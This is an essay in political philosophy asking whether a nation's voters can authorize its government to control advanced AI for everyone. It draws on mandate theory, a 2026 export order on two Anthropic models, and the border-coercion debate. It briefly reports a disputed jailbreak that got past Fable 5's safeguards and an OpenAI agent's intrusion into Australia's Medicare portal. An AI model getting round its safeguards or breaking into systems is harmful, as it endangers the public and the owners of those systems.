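# Can one country's voters authorize their government to control advanced AI on behalf of all humanity?

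## What an election authorizes, and what holding AI for humanity would require

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The governments with jurisdiction over these companies, above all the US government, can decide whether they may train such systems, what the systems may do, and who may use them. These decisions affect people in every country, but only a government's own citizens can vote it out. Defenders of national control reply that a free election is the best authorization anyone has, and that an elected government can hold advanced AI in trust for everyone else. Whether it can is partly a question about AI, but mostly a much older question about what gives a government the right to rule and how far that right extends beyond the people who elected it.

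Several terms in this dispute overlap in ordinary use. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A *controlling state* is one that can decide who builds, uses or goes without such models, and *outsiders* are people who are affected by its decisions but have no vote there. A *mandate* is the authorization that a government claims from having won a free election. *Legitimacy* is the moral right to hold and use political power. *Authority* is the power to put others under a duty to obey. It goes beyond permission to act, since a government can be free to do something without anyone else having a duty to cooperate. *Stewardship*, or trusteeship, means controlling something for the benefit of others and being accountable to them. An *export control* is a law that requires a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreigners.

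### Three different claims

Suppose one household in a village has a workshop. It may make tools there without a vote from its neighbours. It can also decide which neighbours borrow the tools, though they may begin to have a complaint, particularly if they can't farm without the tools. If the household then announces that nobody else may build a workshop, it is claiming that the neighbours owe it obedience, which is a different kind of claim.

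Arguments about national control of AI conflate three claims: that a government may develop AI, that it may decide for others who gets it, and that others have a duty to comply.

The claim to develop AI needs the least justification. The state needs legal power at home, and what it builds must not wrong anyone abroad. An election helps establish the legal power but doesn't prevent the wrong, because a system that endangers people in other countries is just as dangerous after voters in this one approve it.

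It is harder to say whether a national election can authorize a government to decide who gets AI. States often withhold things from foreigners, and few people think foreigners should vote on each refusal. The case for deciding without them weakens as the thing withheld becomes essential. It weakens further when the state also restricts what third parties may pass on.

A government has authority in the strict sense when others have a duty to comply with its rules, and their obedience is poor evidence of that duty. If a foreign company follows an American rule because it fears losing its American suppliers, its compliance shows that the United States is powerful, but the company may have no duty to comply.

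### The powers and whom they reach

A state that controlled advanced AI could build frontier models or hold them back, set the rules they follow, grant or refuse access, and stop others from building them.

Building advanced AI affects people abroad even though it doesn't require them to obey anything. A system that misbehaves on a network can do damage in any country, and a government that holds back a useful system also holds it back from foreign patients and firms. Lazar and Pascal (2023) object in *AGI and Democracy* that even at home the public has never chosen whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They argue that a few people at very few companies are deciding to pursue AGI although it would affect everyone, and that guardrails on how companies build it don't settle whether anyone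 wants it built. Their argument is aimed at companies, but if the fault in a company's decision is that it affects everyone and almost nobody took part, a decision by one nation's voters has the same fault to a lesser degree.

A model's rules affect all its users, wherever they live, and for now companies mostly have the power to set them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a 79-page "constitution" for Claude in January 2026. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Claude operates in dozens of countries, while a team in San Francisco determined its values.

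A government can pressure such a company. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American firm, and Anthropic sued. According to several press accounts that Abiri collects, American forces kept using Claude to help identify targets in the strikes on Iran that March. The limit on weapons would have protected foreigners as much as anyone, but the limit on surveillance covered only Americans. The people with the most at stake in the targeting had no part in the dispute.

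Control over access is different because it is meant to affect outsiders. Governments use export controls to decide which foreigners may obtain a product or technology.

A duty to comply matters most when a state tries to stop others from building advanced AI, because without that duty the state is relying on pressure or force. It can try to stop them through treaties, supply cutoffs or threats. Those who give way lose something they might have built for themselves, which is a greater loss than being denied something that someone else built.

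### One election against the world's population

The American electorate is small compared with the number of people these powers could reach. *Statistics of the Presidential and Congressional Election of November 5, 2024* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) records 155,409,352 votes for president, of which 76,981,695 were on the Republican line for Donald Trump. The world had about 8.2 billion people, so the winner's votes came from about 0.94 percent of humanity, and all votes cast came from about 1.9 percent.

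The Clerk's table lists votes by party line, so it leaves out some that Trump received on other lines. The figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2024 election numbers* imply that he received about 77.3 million votes in total, which still rounds to 0.94 percent.

Trump's voters make up about one percent of humanity, but that alone does not show that his government cannot speak for the rest. If the share of humanity behind a government decided what it may do, no national government could do anything with effects abroad, and some such acts are plainly acceptable. An Indian general election draws several times as many voters as an American one, but nobody infers that India's government has several times the right to run other countries' affairs. Population share also fails as a test inside the United States. Trump's voters were under a quarter of the people living there, including children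 and non-citizens, yet most Americans who voted against him still accept that he holds the office rightfully.

They have a place in the process that a Kenyan or a Korean lacks. They could have voted, or they have representatives who answer to people like them, and they get another chance in four years. Some philosophers think such a place is owed to everyone whose interests a decision affects (the all-affected principle), while others think it is owed only to those whom the decision binds or coerces (the all-subjected principle). On either view, authorization depends on the relation between the people who make a decision and the people who have to live with it. The percentage is at most a rough sign of how many people stand outside that relation, though it is enough to refute the claim that a president speaks for humanity because so many people chose him.

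### Mandates at home

All this grants that American voters, at least, have authorized something about AI. It isn't obvious that they have.

People talk about mandates after every election. *Does Obama Have a “Mandate”?* (2008), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, found 204 news stories containing "Obama", "election" and "mandate" within weeks of that year's vote. According to the post, "mandate" in popular use tends to mean that the result endorses the winner's policy proposals.

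The political scientist Robert Dahl criticized that idea in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988) and again in a 1990 article. He accepted that an election gives the winner constitutional and legal authority, and that it shows, at a minimum, that more voters put this candidate first than any other. The theory of the mandate adds that a clear majority preferred the winner *because of* his policies and wants him to pursue them, and that his policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees. That conclusion depends entirely on the added claim about voters' reasons, but a ballot records only which candidate a voter chose.

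Surveys can recover some of the voters' reasons, and Dahl drew here on the work of fellow political scientist Stanley Kelley. Even after the landslides of 1964 and 1972, no more than 21 percent of respondents gave any one of the winners' popular policies as a reason to like the candidates or their parties. In 1980, a substantial share of Ronald Reagan's voters cared more about removing Jimmy Carter. Such analysis also appears years after the winner has announced what the voters meant.

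By Dahl's standards, the 2024 election is a mixed case. He treated a popular majority as a minimum, and Trump fell just short of one on either count of the vote. But the Republicans won both houses of Congress, which they did not do in either of the elections Reagan won.

None of that concerns AI in particular. The 2024 Republican platform did promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, so there is some basis for claiming a mandate for light regulation. But anyone claiming it would still have to show that a majority voted for Trump wanting that, and the repeal was one promise in a long list. Kelley's fuller statement of the theory adds that, outside emergencies, governments should not make major changes that the electorate has had no chance to consider. That condition makes it harder to claim a mandate over AI in 2026, because voters in November 2024 had little occasion to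 consider AI agents that hack into other companies' systems. A government might reasonably plead emergency, but its justification would then be the emergency rather than the election.

Members of Congress behave differently after an election they see as a mandate, but the mandate is still their belief about what voters had in mind.

Dahl concluded that the winner of an election gets the "legitimate authority, right, and opportunity" to try to have policies adopted by constitutional means. This arrangement serves Americans well. If a president proposes an AI law, Congress can refuse to pass it, courts can strike it down, and voters who hate it can elect somebody else. Those chances to resist are much of the reason the losing side should accept the outcome, and people outside the country have very few of them. Dahl's argument therefore leaves a president with a modest but sound claim to authority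 over Americans. But it rejects the idea that an election expresses the voice of the people, which was the only part of the claim that seemed to apply abroad, and what remains is a procedure in which foreigners have no part.

If elections don't reveal what Americans want from AI, they have to be asked directly. One detailed attempt did this for a model's rules, though not for the law. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles. The resulting list overlapped by about half with the company's own and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's list, and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning.

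Abiri, who wants public institutions to take over this work, emphasizes the half of the public constitution that differed from Anthropic's and criticizes the company for not mentioning the experiment in its 2026 constitution. A thousand people did not authorize anything by answering researchers' questions, but their answers suggest that the public's wishes cannot be inferred from an American company's choices. Every participant was American, so a public constitution made this way might give users in Ohio a say but would not give one to users in Nairobi.

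### The White House accord and the duty to account

The elected government's most visible use of its position towards the AI companies so far takes up one page. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the Hindustan Times report *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out, each company is to have four layers of control:

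- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its own board, which receives the reports.

The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign the accord, which is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding." He also compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

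Strictly speaking, the government exercised no authority that day, because it imposed no legal duty on anyone. The president used the prestige of his office to support promises that companies made about their own conduct.

A fair defence of this approach is that a government can learn from a voluntary scheme before it legislates, and the text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start". Work on it did continue. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a meeting on 3 December at which the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the same January date, they "will aim" to have had a board committee review their compliance.

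Stewardship requires more than controls, because a steward must also account to the people whose interests are at stake. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, observes that the auditors' reports go only to the companies' own boards and not to any public authority. A board, as Lazar and Pascal had argued, cannot adequately represent the societies that AGI would change. American voters receive no account through the accord either. Publishing the reports would not be enough, since under Abiri's distinction between transparency and legitimacy, a company can disclose what it is doing without being accountable to the people it informs.

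The president might serve as steward instead of the companies. Theodore Roosevelt, whom Dahl quotes, called the president "a steward of the people", entitled to do whatever the nation needed unless the Constitution or a law forbade it. At home, Congress and the next election keep some check on such a president. But that election also gives the president a reason to put Americans' interests ahead of foreigners', since only Americans can vote the president out.

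A defender can rightly answer that trustees don't need their beneficiaries' votes, since a child doesn't elect the trustee of her inheritance. Winning an election is therefore neither necessary for trusteeship nor a way to acquire it. But a court can demand the trustee's accounts and remove him if the money is gone. A trustee of AI for humanity would need to answer to a similar body, one open to people outside the country and able to do more than receive reports.

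According to Görgen, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

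## The June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two AI models

In June 2026, three months before the accord, the US government used legal force on Anthropic, one of the companies that later signed it. For eighteen days, the government required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use two of Anthropic's models. It was deciding for foreigners whether they could use a frontier model, and there is a fairly good record of what they could do about it.

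### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to a guide for companies in the National Law Review. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited group of partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that if a user asked Fable 5 certain questions about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answered instead.

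Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* describes a copy of it. Lutnick required the company to apply for a licence before giving either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, "wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties, and he did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

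The order restricted access by nationality as well as location. It barred everyone abroad, foreigners living in the United States without permanent residency, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product used by "hundreds of millions of people".

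On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reddie (2026) quotes these terms in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic described the organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the public model, stayed off until Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. It came back worldwide the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) had announced.

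In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Gold (2026) noted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that neither side said what the company had changed in Fable 5 to satisfy him.

### The reported way round the safeguards

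David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that the administration issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

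Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find without a bypass. Anthropic also said that the government had so far given only verbal evidence. It added that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying this standard consistently would stop every new release in the industry.

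Nobody outside the dispute can check which account is right, and Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor. But there are also reasons to doubt the government's account. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that such information helps defenders far more than attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Anselm Küsters of the European think tank cep called a standard applied so selectively "ultimately a political tool".

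The same commentary, cep's *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5*, mentions a report, based on one anonymous source, that a group linked to the Chinese government had gained access to Mythos 5. If the report is true, the order makes more sense, because a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had never been released to the public.

### Whether using a model is an export

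Lutnick relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau usually imposes export controls through published rules, but it can also tell one company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but there is no known earlier case of an export control on a particular frontier model.

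The letter's legal basis had a gap, because export rules did not clearly cover remote use of a model. A person in Paris who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of software as something other than an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

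To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government also had to rely on the "deemed export" doctrine, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a shipment to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases anything. The government's best reply is that a rival laboratory can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this. However, the regulations don't treat a similar case as a deemed export: a company may give a foreigner a finished program without triggering the doctrine, even though a programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

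The order was also far broader than the rule Lutnick cited, which covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. Mondaq acknowledges that a risk from foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities. But a licence requirement for every foreigner in every country, including Canadians and Britons, is unprecedented.

### Who could go to court

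Anthropic could have challenged the letter but chose to comply and negotiate. Its customers were in a harder position. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the administrative law that requires agencies to give notice and lets courts review their actions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A challenger therefore needs another ground, such as a claim that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

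One customer, the San Jose company Legion LegalTech, which makes drafting software for lawyers, sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential". The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Their loss came before the court as part of their employer's complaint. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, also lost access while it was evaluating the models.

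Anthropic fared better, at least for a while, in its separate dispute with the Pentagon over the supply chain label. In late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found that the label violated the company's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The company's protection was evidently unreliable, but two courts did examine the government's reasons. A company in Lyon would have struggled to make the same constitutional argument, because the Supreme Court held in 2020, in a case about foreign aid groups, that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

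### Europe's response

The European Commission objected within two days. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported on 14 June that Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The Commission thus accepted that Washington may act in an emergency and objected only to its treating allies like adversaries.

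Regnier also said the episode showed why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, and European politicians took up that point. Semafor reported that leaders united in calling for the continent's own frontier models. A French far-right politician argued that nations without their own will always depend on other powers' choices, a point many of his opponents would have accepted that week.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* shows that researchers were less united. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models, because the Americans can turn theirs off at any time for unclear reasons. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Matthias Hein of Tübingen thought Europe would need several AI companies, because nobody should count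 on a commercial firm to keep publishing its models' weights.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought this plan would fail. He said Europe won't be able to compete with the United States in building models like Fable 5. He thought Europe should instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy.

Röttger's plan would have to rely mostly on its threats. A contract with Anthropic would have been useless on 12 June, because the company obeyed its own government within hours and could not have promised otherwise. Still, the plan could start now, whereas the alternative lacks what it needs. According to Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the French company Mistral has fallen far behind, and Europe is short of large data centres and the electricity to run them.

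### Access that depends on someone else's will

Most of these Europeans would have found eighteen days without Fable 5 tolerable, but they were alarmed to learn that it could happen. Republican political theory, an old tradition unrelated to the US Republican Party, tries to explain why that alarm is reasonable.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) starts from a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives an order that the slave minds, the slave is unfree because he can do what he wants only as long as the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means being exposed to a power that another person can use at will, even if he never uses it. Whether a power dominates someone depends on who controls it. A tax collector interferes with a citizen but doesn't dominate her if she can contest the tax and has a share in deciding who sets it.

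In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit applied the idea to states. *What Is a Free State?* (2016), by Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, developed it further. It argues that a free state neither dominates its own citizens nor is dominated by outside powers, and that under globalization states need common institutions to stay free. On this view, France and Canada have a complaint about the June order as self-governing countries, in addition to the complaints of individual subscribers. For example, if the French parliament decides that public hospitals should use AI to read scans, but an official in Washington can switch the model off by letter, the hospitals can carry out that decision only as long as the official allows it.

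So restoring access on 1 July did not correct the wrong. European users had the same service as on 11 June, but they could lose it just as easily as before the order, when hardly anyone complained.

This argument risks applying too widely. If depending on a foreign supplier's goodwill is domination, every country that imports gas or medicines is dominated, and the term is too broad to be useful. A republican needs to say that domination comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is to leave and how freely the other party can act. By this measure, it was mild for most users in June 2026, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and GPT-5.5 was still for sale. It would be much worse in the economy that Geiping described, where ordinary processes no longer work without strong AI.

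Leaving was also difficult because the nearest substitutes were American too. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The White House had asked it to do this. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards wider release, and President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation of this kind. But OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". A company would find it hard to refuse a request from a government that had just forced its rival's best models offline. And because the government hadn't ordered the limited release, customers waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge.

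The objections to the order don't justify leaving the decision to the companies. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its customers for its own reasons, and foreign governments don't control Anthropic either. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told DW that Anthropic, not the administration, had overreached. A republican could agree that Anthropic overreached and still object to the order.

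### Withholding what American firms make

An American defender of the order can answer that nobody abroad had a right to Fable 5, since Anthropic might never have built it. Lutnick put a duty on an American company, over which the elected government plainly has authority, and gave no orders to foreigners. If the United States only refused to share the model, then calling this domination treats a disappointment as an injustice.

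Much of that is right. The order didn't claim that people in Canada owed the United States obedience, and a domestic mandate gives it some support. But Pettit counts certain refusals as interference, such as a pharmacist refusing, without good reason, to sell someone an urgently needed medicine. The typical subscriber's need for Fable 5 was nowhere near that urgent, though the need was closer for people who defend computer networks. The German internet industry association eco said in *Anthropic Embargo* (2026) that such models help find vulnerabilities and detect attacks faster.

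The defence also treats the model as though it belonged to the state. Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5 and its foreign customers wanted to buy it, so the government was blocking a trade between others, which takes more justification than refusing to sell its own property. Governments are often right to block weapons sales, but in those cases they can usually say what the danger is and which buyers pose it.

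### The emergency defence

If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, millions of people had access to something close to a cyber weapon, and it would have been reckless for the government to write to Brussels and wait for a reply. Warning foreign governments might also have tipped off attackers. Acting without consulting them first can be consistent with republican political theory, in which a power to act quickly needn't be arbitrary if the people affected can call its holder to account afterwards.

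The emergency therefore excuses the lack of consultation before 12 June, but it is a much weaker excuse for how the government acted over the following eighteen days. Lutnick set no end date for the order. His officials were meeting Anthropic's technical staff by Monday 15 June, so they had time to talk, and they could have published an outline of the danger that week. The public learned the letter's contents because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

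The order was also poorly suited to the emergency. An American criminal who knew the bypass could have misused Fable 5 as easily as a Russian one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality that Friday evening, the model would have stayed available across the United States with the bypass still working, while British government testers lost access. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from helping to fix the problem, and the department took two weeks to exempt them.

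A more charitable explanation is that officials wanted the model offline and export law was the fastest tool they had. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that, without broader safety regulation of AI, Commerce may have no tool except one-off private letters. In that case, the nationality rule was partly a side effect of using export law. That makes the officials' motives less suspect, but foreigners still lost access because of a gap in American law that they have no way to fix.

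### What notice, reasons and review would have changed

Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power days before the letter, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. The company objected that the June order lacked a transparent and fair process. How much such a process would have helped outsiders depends on which parts of it extended to them.

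Advance notice might have made things worse for foreigners. With a week's warning, Anthropic could perhaps have built a nationality check, and then only foreigners would have lost the models. Instead, American customers lost them too, so they had reason to complain and Legion had reason to sue. The government also had to worry about confidence in the American AI industry. Americans applied pressure for their own sake, and foreigners benefited. Notifying only the UK's testers would have been more useful, since they knew the models well and might have checked the jailbreak within days.

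Published reasons would have helped more. Just Security asks for a description of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models shared it. Then anyone could have tested the technique on GPT-5.5 to see whether Anthropic was right. The government might have had to restrict more models or drop the order sooner, and allies would have known how to regain access.

Court review would have constrained the department, but American courts would have asked whether a prompt and its answer amount to an export under American law. A Canadian developer could win or lose that case without any judge weighing the effect on Canada. To protect foreigners as foreigners, the reviewing body would have to give their interests weight in their own right. Some legal scholars think states already owe foreigners roughly this. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*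 proposes something more modest, a standing transatlantic forum where governments and regulators would deal with such conflicts.

Pettit distinguishes two ways to escape domination. The weaker party can acquire enough power to hit back, or both parties can submit to rules that neither controls alone. European models and Röttger's trade threats are examples of the first, and a forum could grow into the second. The first is quicker, but it helps only countries with leverage. The EU has a market that American companies want, while Kenya could not credibly threaten to withhold data centre investment.

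### The power after June

The government retained power over access to the models after it lifted the controls. Even after 1 July, only selected American organizations had Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over wider access for its domestic and international partners, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In an action plan of 7 July, the European Commission acknowledged that non-transparent processes often determine whether frontier capabilities are available at all, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026). In November the law professor Alberto Alemanno still described Europe's dependence as unsolved. In IEP Bocconi's *Alberto Alemanno*, he notes that Canada, Japan and South Korea have the same problem, and he sees an opportunity in an alliance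 with them.

No second export order against a named AI model appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the government has stopped using the power, because "is informed" letters are confidential. The June letter became public because Anthropic announced it the same evening, when it had to explain to customers why two of its models were no longer available.

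## Border control: when people outside a state are owed a say in its decisions

A French engineer who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could complain that nobody in Washington had asked her. A Mexican whom US officers turn back at the border could make the same complaint, and political philosophers have studied his case for much longer. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that nobody who believes in democracy at home can consistently give him the usual answer, that a country's entry rules are its own citizens' business.

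### Abizadeh's argument

Abizadeh starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy. To run her own life, a person needs the mental capacities to make plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from other people's wills. Coercion often leaves her capacities and most of her options intact, but it always takes away some independence. Anyone who values autonomy therefore has to ask what could justify state coercion.

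On Abizadeh's account, liberals and democrats answer differently. A liberal asks whether the state *could* justify its laws to each person as a free and equal being, and a wise dictator's laws might pass that test. A democrat also wants the people living under the laws to have a real part in making them, directly or through representatives. Given the democratic standard, the rest of the argument is short:

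1. A state owes a democratic justification for its coercion to everyone whom it subjects to that coercion.
2. A state's border regime subjects foreigners to coercion as well as citizens.
3. So the state owes a democratic justification for its border regime to foreigners as well as citizens.

Abizadeh argues from a version of the all-subjected principle. He could have reached his conclusion more easily from the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests are at stake, but he used the narrower principle to show that he didn't need the wider one.

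Abizadeh's conclusion is about who should control a border, and it is compatible with strict controls. Citizens and foreigners might agree on tight limits through a joint institution, or a global body might hand control back to each state. No such global body exists, so in his view today's unilateral border regimes lack democratic legitimacy.

Abizadeh argues that a state can subject someone to coercion without ever changing what she does, so premise 2 applies even to people who will never go near the border. A law against murder threatens everyone with prison, including people who would never kill anybody. In the same way, he argues, US border law subjects a Zambian to coercion even if she has no wish to leave Zambia, because American officers have the authority and the means to stop her by force if she tries to enter. If the US government merely disapproved of her coming, without threatening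 force, it would not be coercing her.

### Miller's reply, and a better one

David Miller disputed the second premise in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), arguing that border controls prevent people from doing something but don't coerce them. In his sense, coercion makes a person do one particular thing, while prevention closes off one thing and leaves the rest open. If Jane tells Peter that she won't come to dinner if he picks a certain Thai restaurant, she rules out an option without damaging his autonomy. If the owner of a remote Scottish island posts armed guards to keep visitors off, it would be strange to say that he is coercing the whole human race.

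So for Miller, a Zambian whom the United States excludes can still lead a full life in Zambia or elsewhere. He thinks the controls restrict her freedom but don't entitle her to vote on them. He makes an exception when exclusion leaves someone without an adequate range of options, because it then undermines her autonomy and gives her a democratic claim.

Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answered that a law against murder also rules out only one action. By Miller's test, a state could impose that law, and much of property law, on people who had no say in it. Abizadeh then changed the restaurant example so that Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he eats there. Peter can still eat anywhere else, but Jane is plainly coercing him. Miller had made a similar point in 1989 against the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that general laws don't coerce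 people who can avoid breaking them. Miller replied that someone who obeys to escape the penalty has still given way to a threat.

Abizadeh's argument is the more convincing one in this exchange. A stronger objection is that border guards coerce some people but not everyone. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, James describes cycling past the maximum-security prison in his town. Visitors have to submit to checks and searches, but he doesn't think the prison subjects him to coercion until he applies to visit or a court sends him there. He thinks the same is true of a foreigner who has taken no step towards entering the United States.

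The comparison is awkward in one respect, because an American cyclist can vote for the people who write the prison's visiting rules. It also doesn't cover foreigners whose visa applications have failed. James deals with them separately, holding that a state needs democratic legitimation only from people who live under its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely, and a traveller at an airport does not live under it in that way.

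### Voting on who may vote

Americans might vote to keep decisions about the border, or about AI, among themselves. That vote would settle Canadians' claims to a say only if it was right to leave Canadians out of it, and another vote on who should have taken part would raise the same question again. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983.

One response is to let every people define itself however it likes, even by race or sex. The economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted this, as Song (2012) recounts in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*. Robert Dahl thought it led to absurdities. By Schumpeter's standard, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. If it wasn't one, democracy must include some standard for membership that the existing voters can't override.

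Abizadeh argues that the *demos*, the body of people entitled to rule themselves, has no built-in limits. In principle it includes everyone, and any smaller electorate must be justified to everyone. He therefore objects that people who defend closed borders as national self-determination take for granted which "self" has the right to decide, when that is the point in dispute.

Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, replies that on Abizadeh's view a government would never finish justifying itself. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, Rodin argues that a democratic state needs to satisfy only its own citizens. This argument may well explain why Americans should accept their government. However, it doesn't support a government's claim to control AI on behalf of humanity, because it treats legitimacy as a matter between a state and its citizens.

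The boundary problem doesn't give a Canadian a vote. It does mean that an American election cannot prove that she shouldn't have one.

### Goodin's vote for everyone

Abizadeh would give a say to the people whom a state coerces, while the political philosopher Robert Goodin would give one to everyone whose interests its decisions affect. Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) is the best-known defence of this all-affected principle and shows how widely it applies.

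Suppose Congress votes on whether to give foreign hospitals free use of a medical AI model. Patients abroad gain a great deal if the bill passes, but nothing changes for them if it fails, and someone could then say that the decision never affected them and they had no claim to a vote. On that view, who should have voted depends on the result, which nobody knows until the votes are in. Goodin avoids this problem by counting everyone whom any of the options *could* affect. But somebody has to choose the options, and leaving a bill off the agenda can matter as much as voting it down. Once the principle covers everything that might have been on the agenda, nearly everyone in the world has a claim to vote on nearly everything.

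Goodin knew how impractical this was, so he also considered alternatives. A state could accept limits on what it may do to outsiders, or compensate them for the harm it causes.

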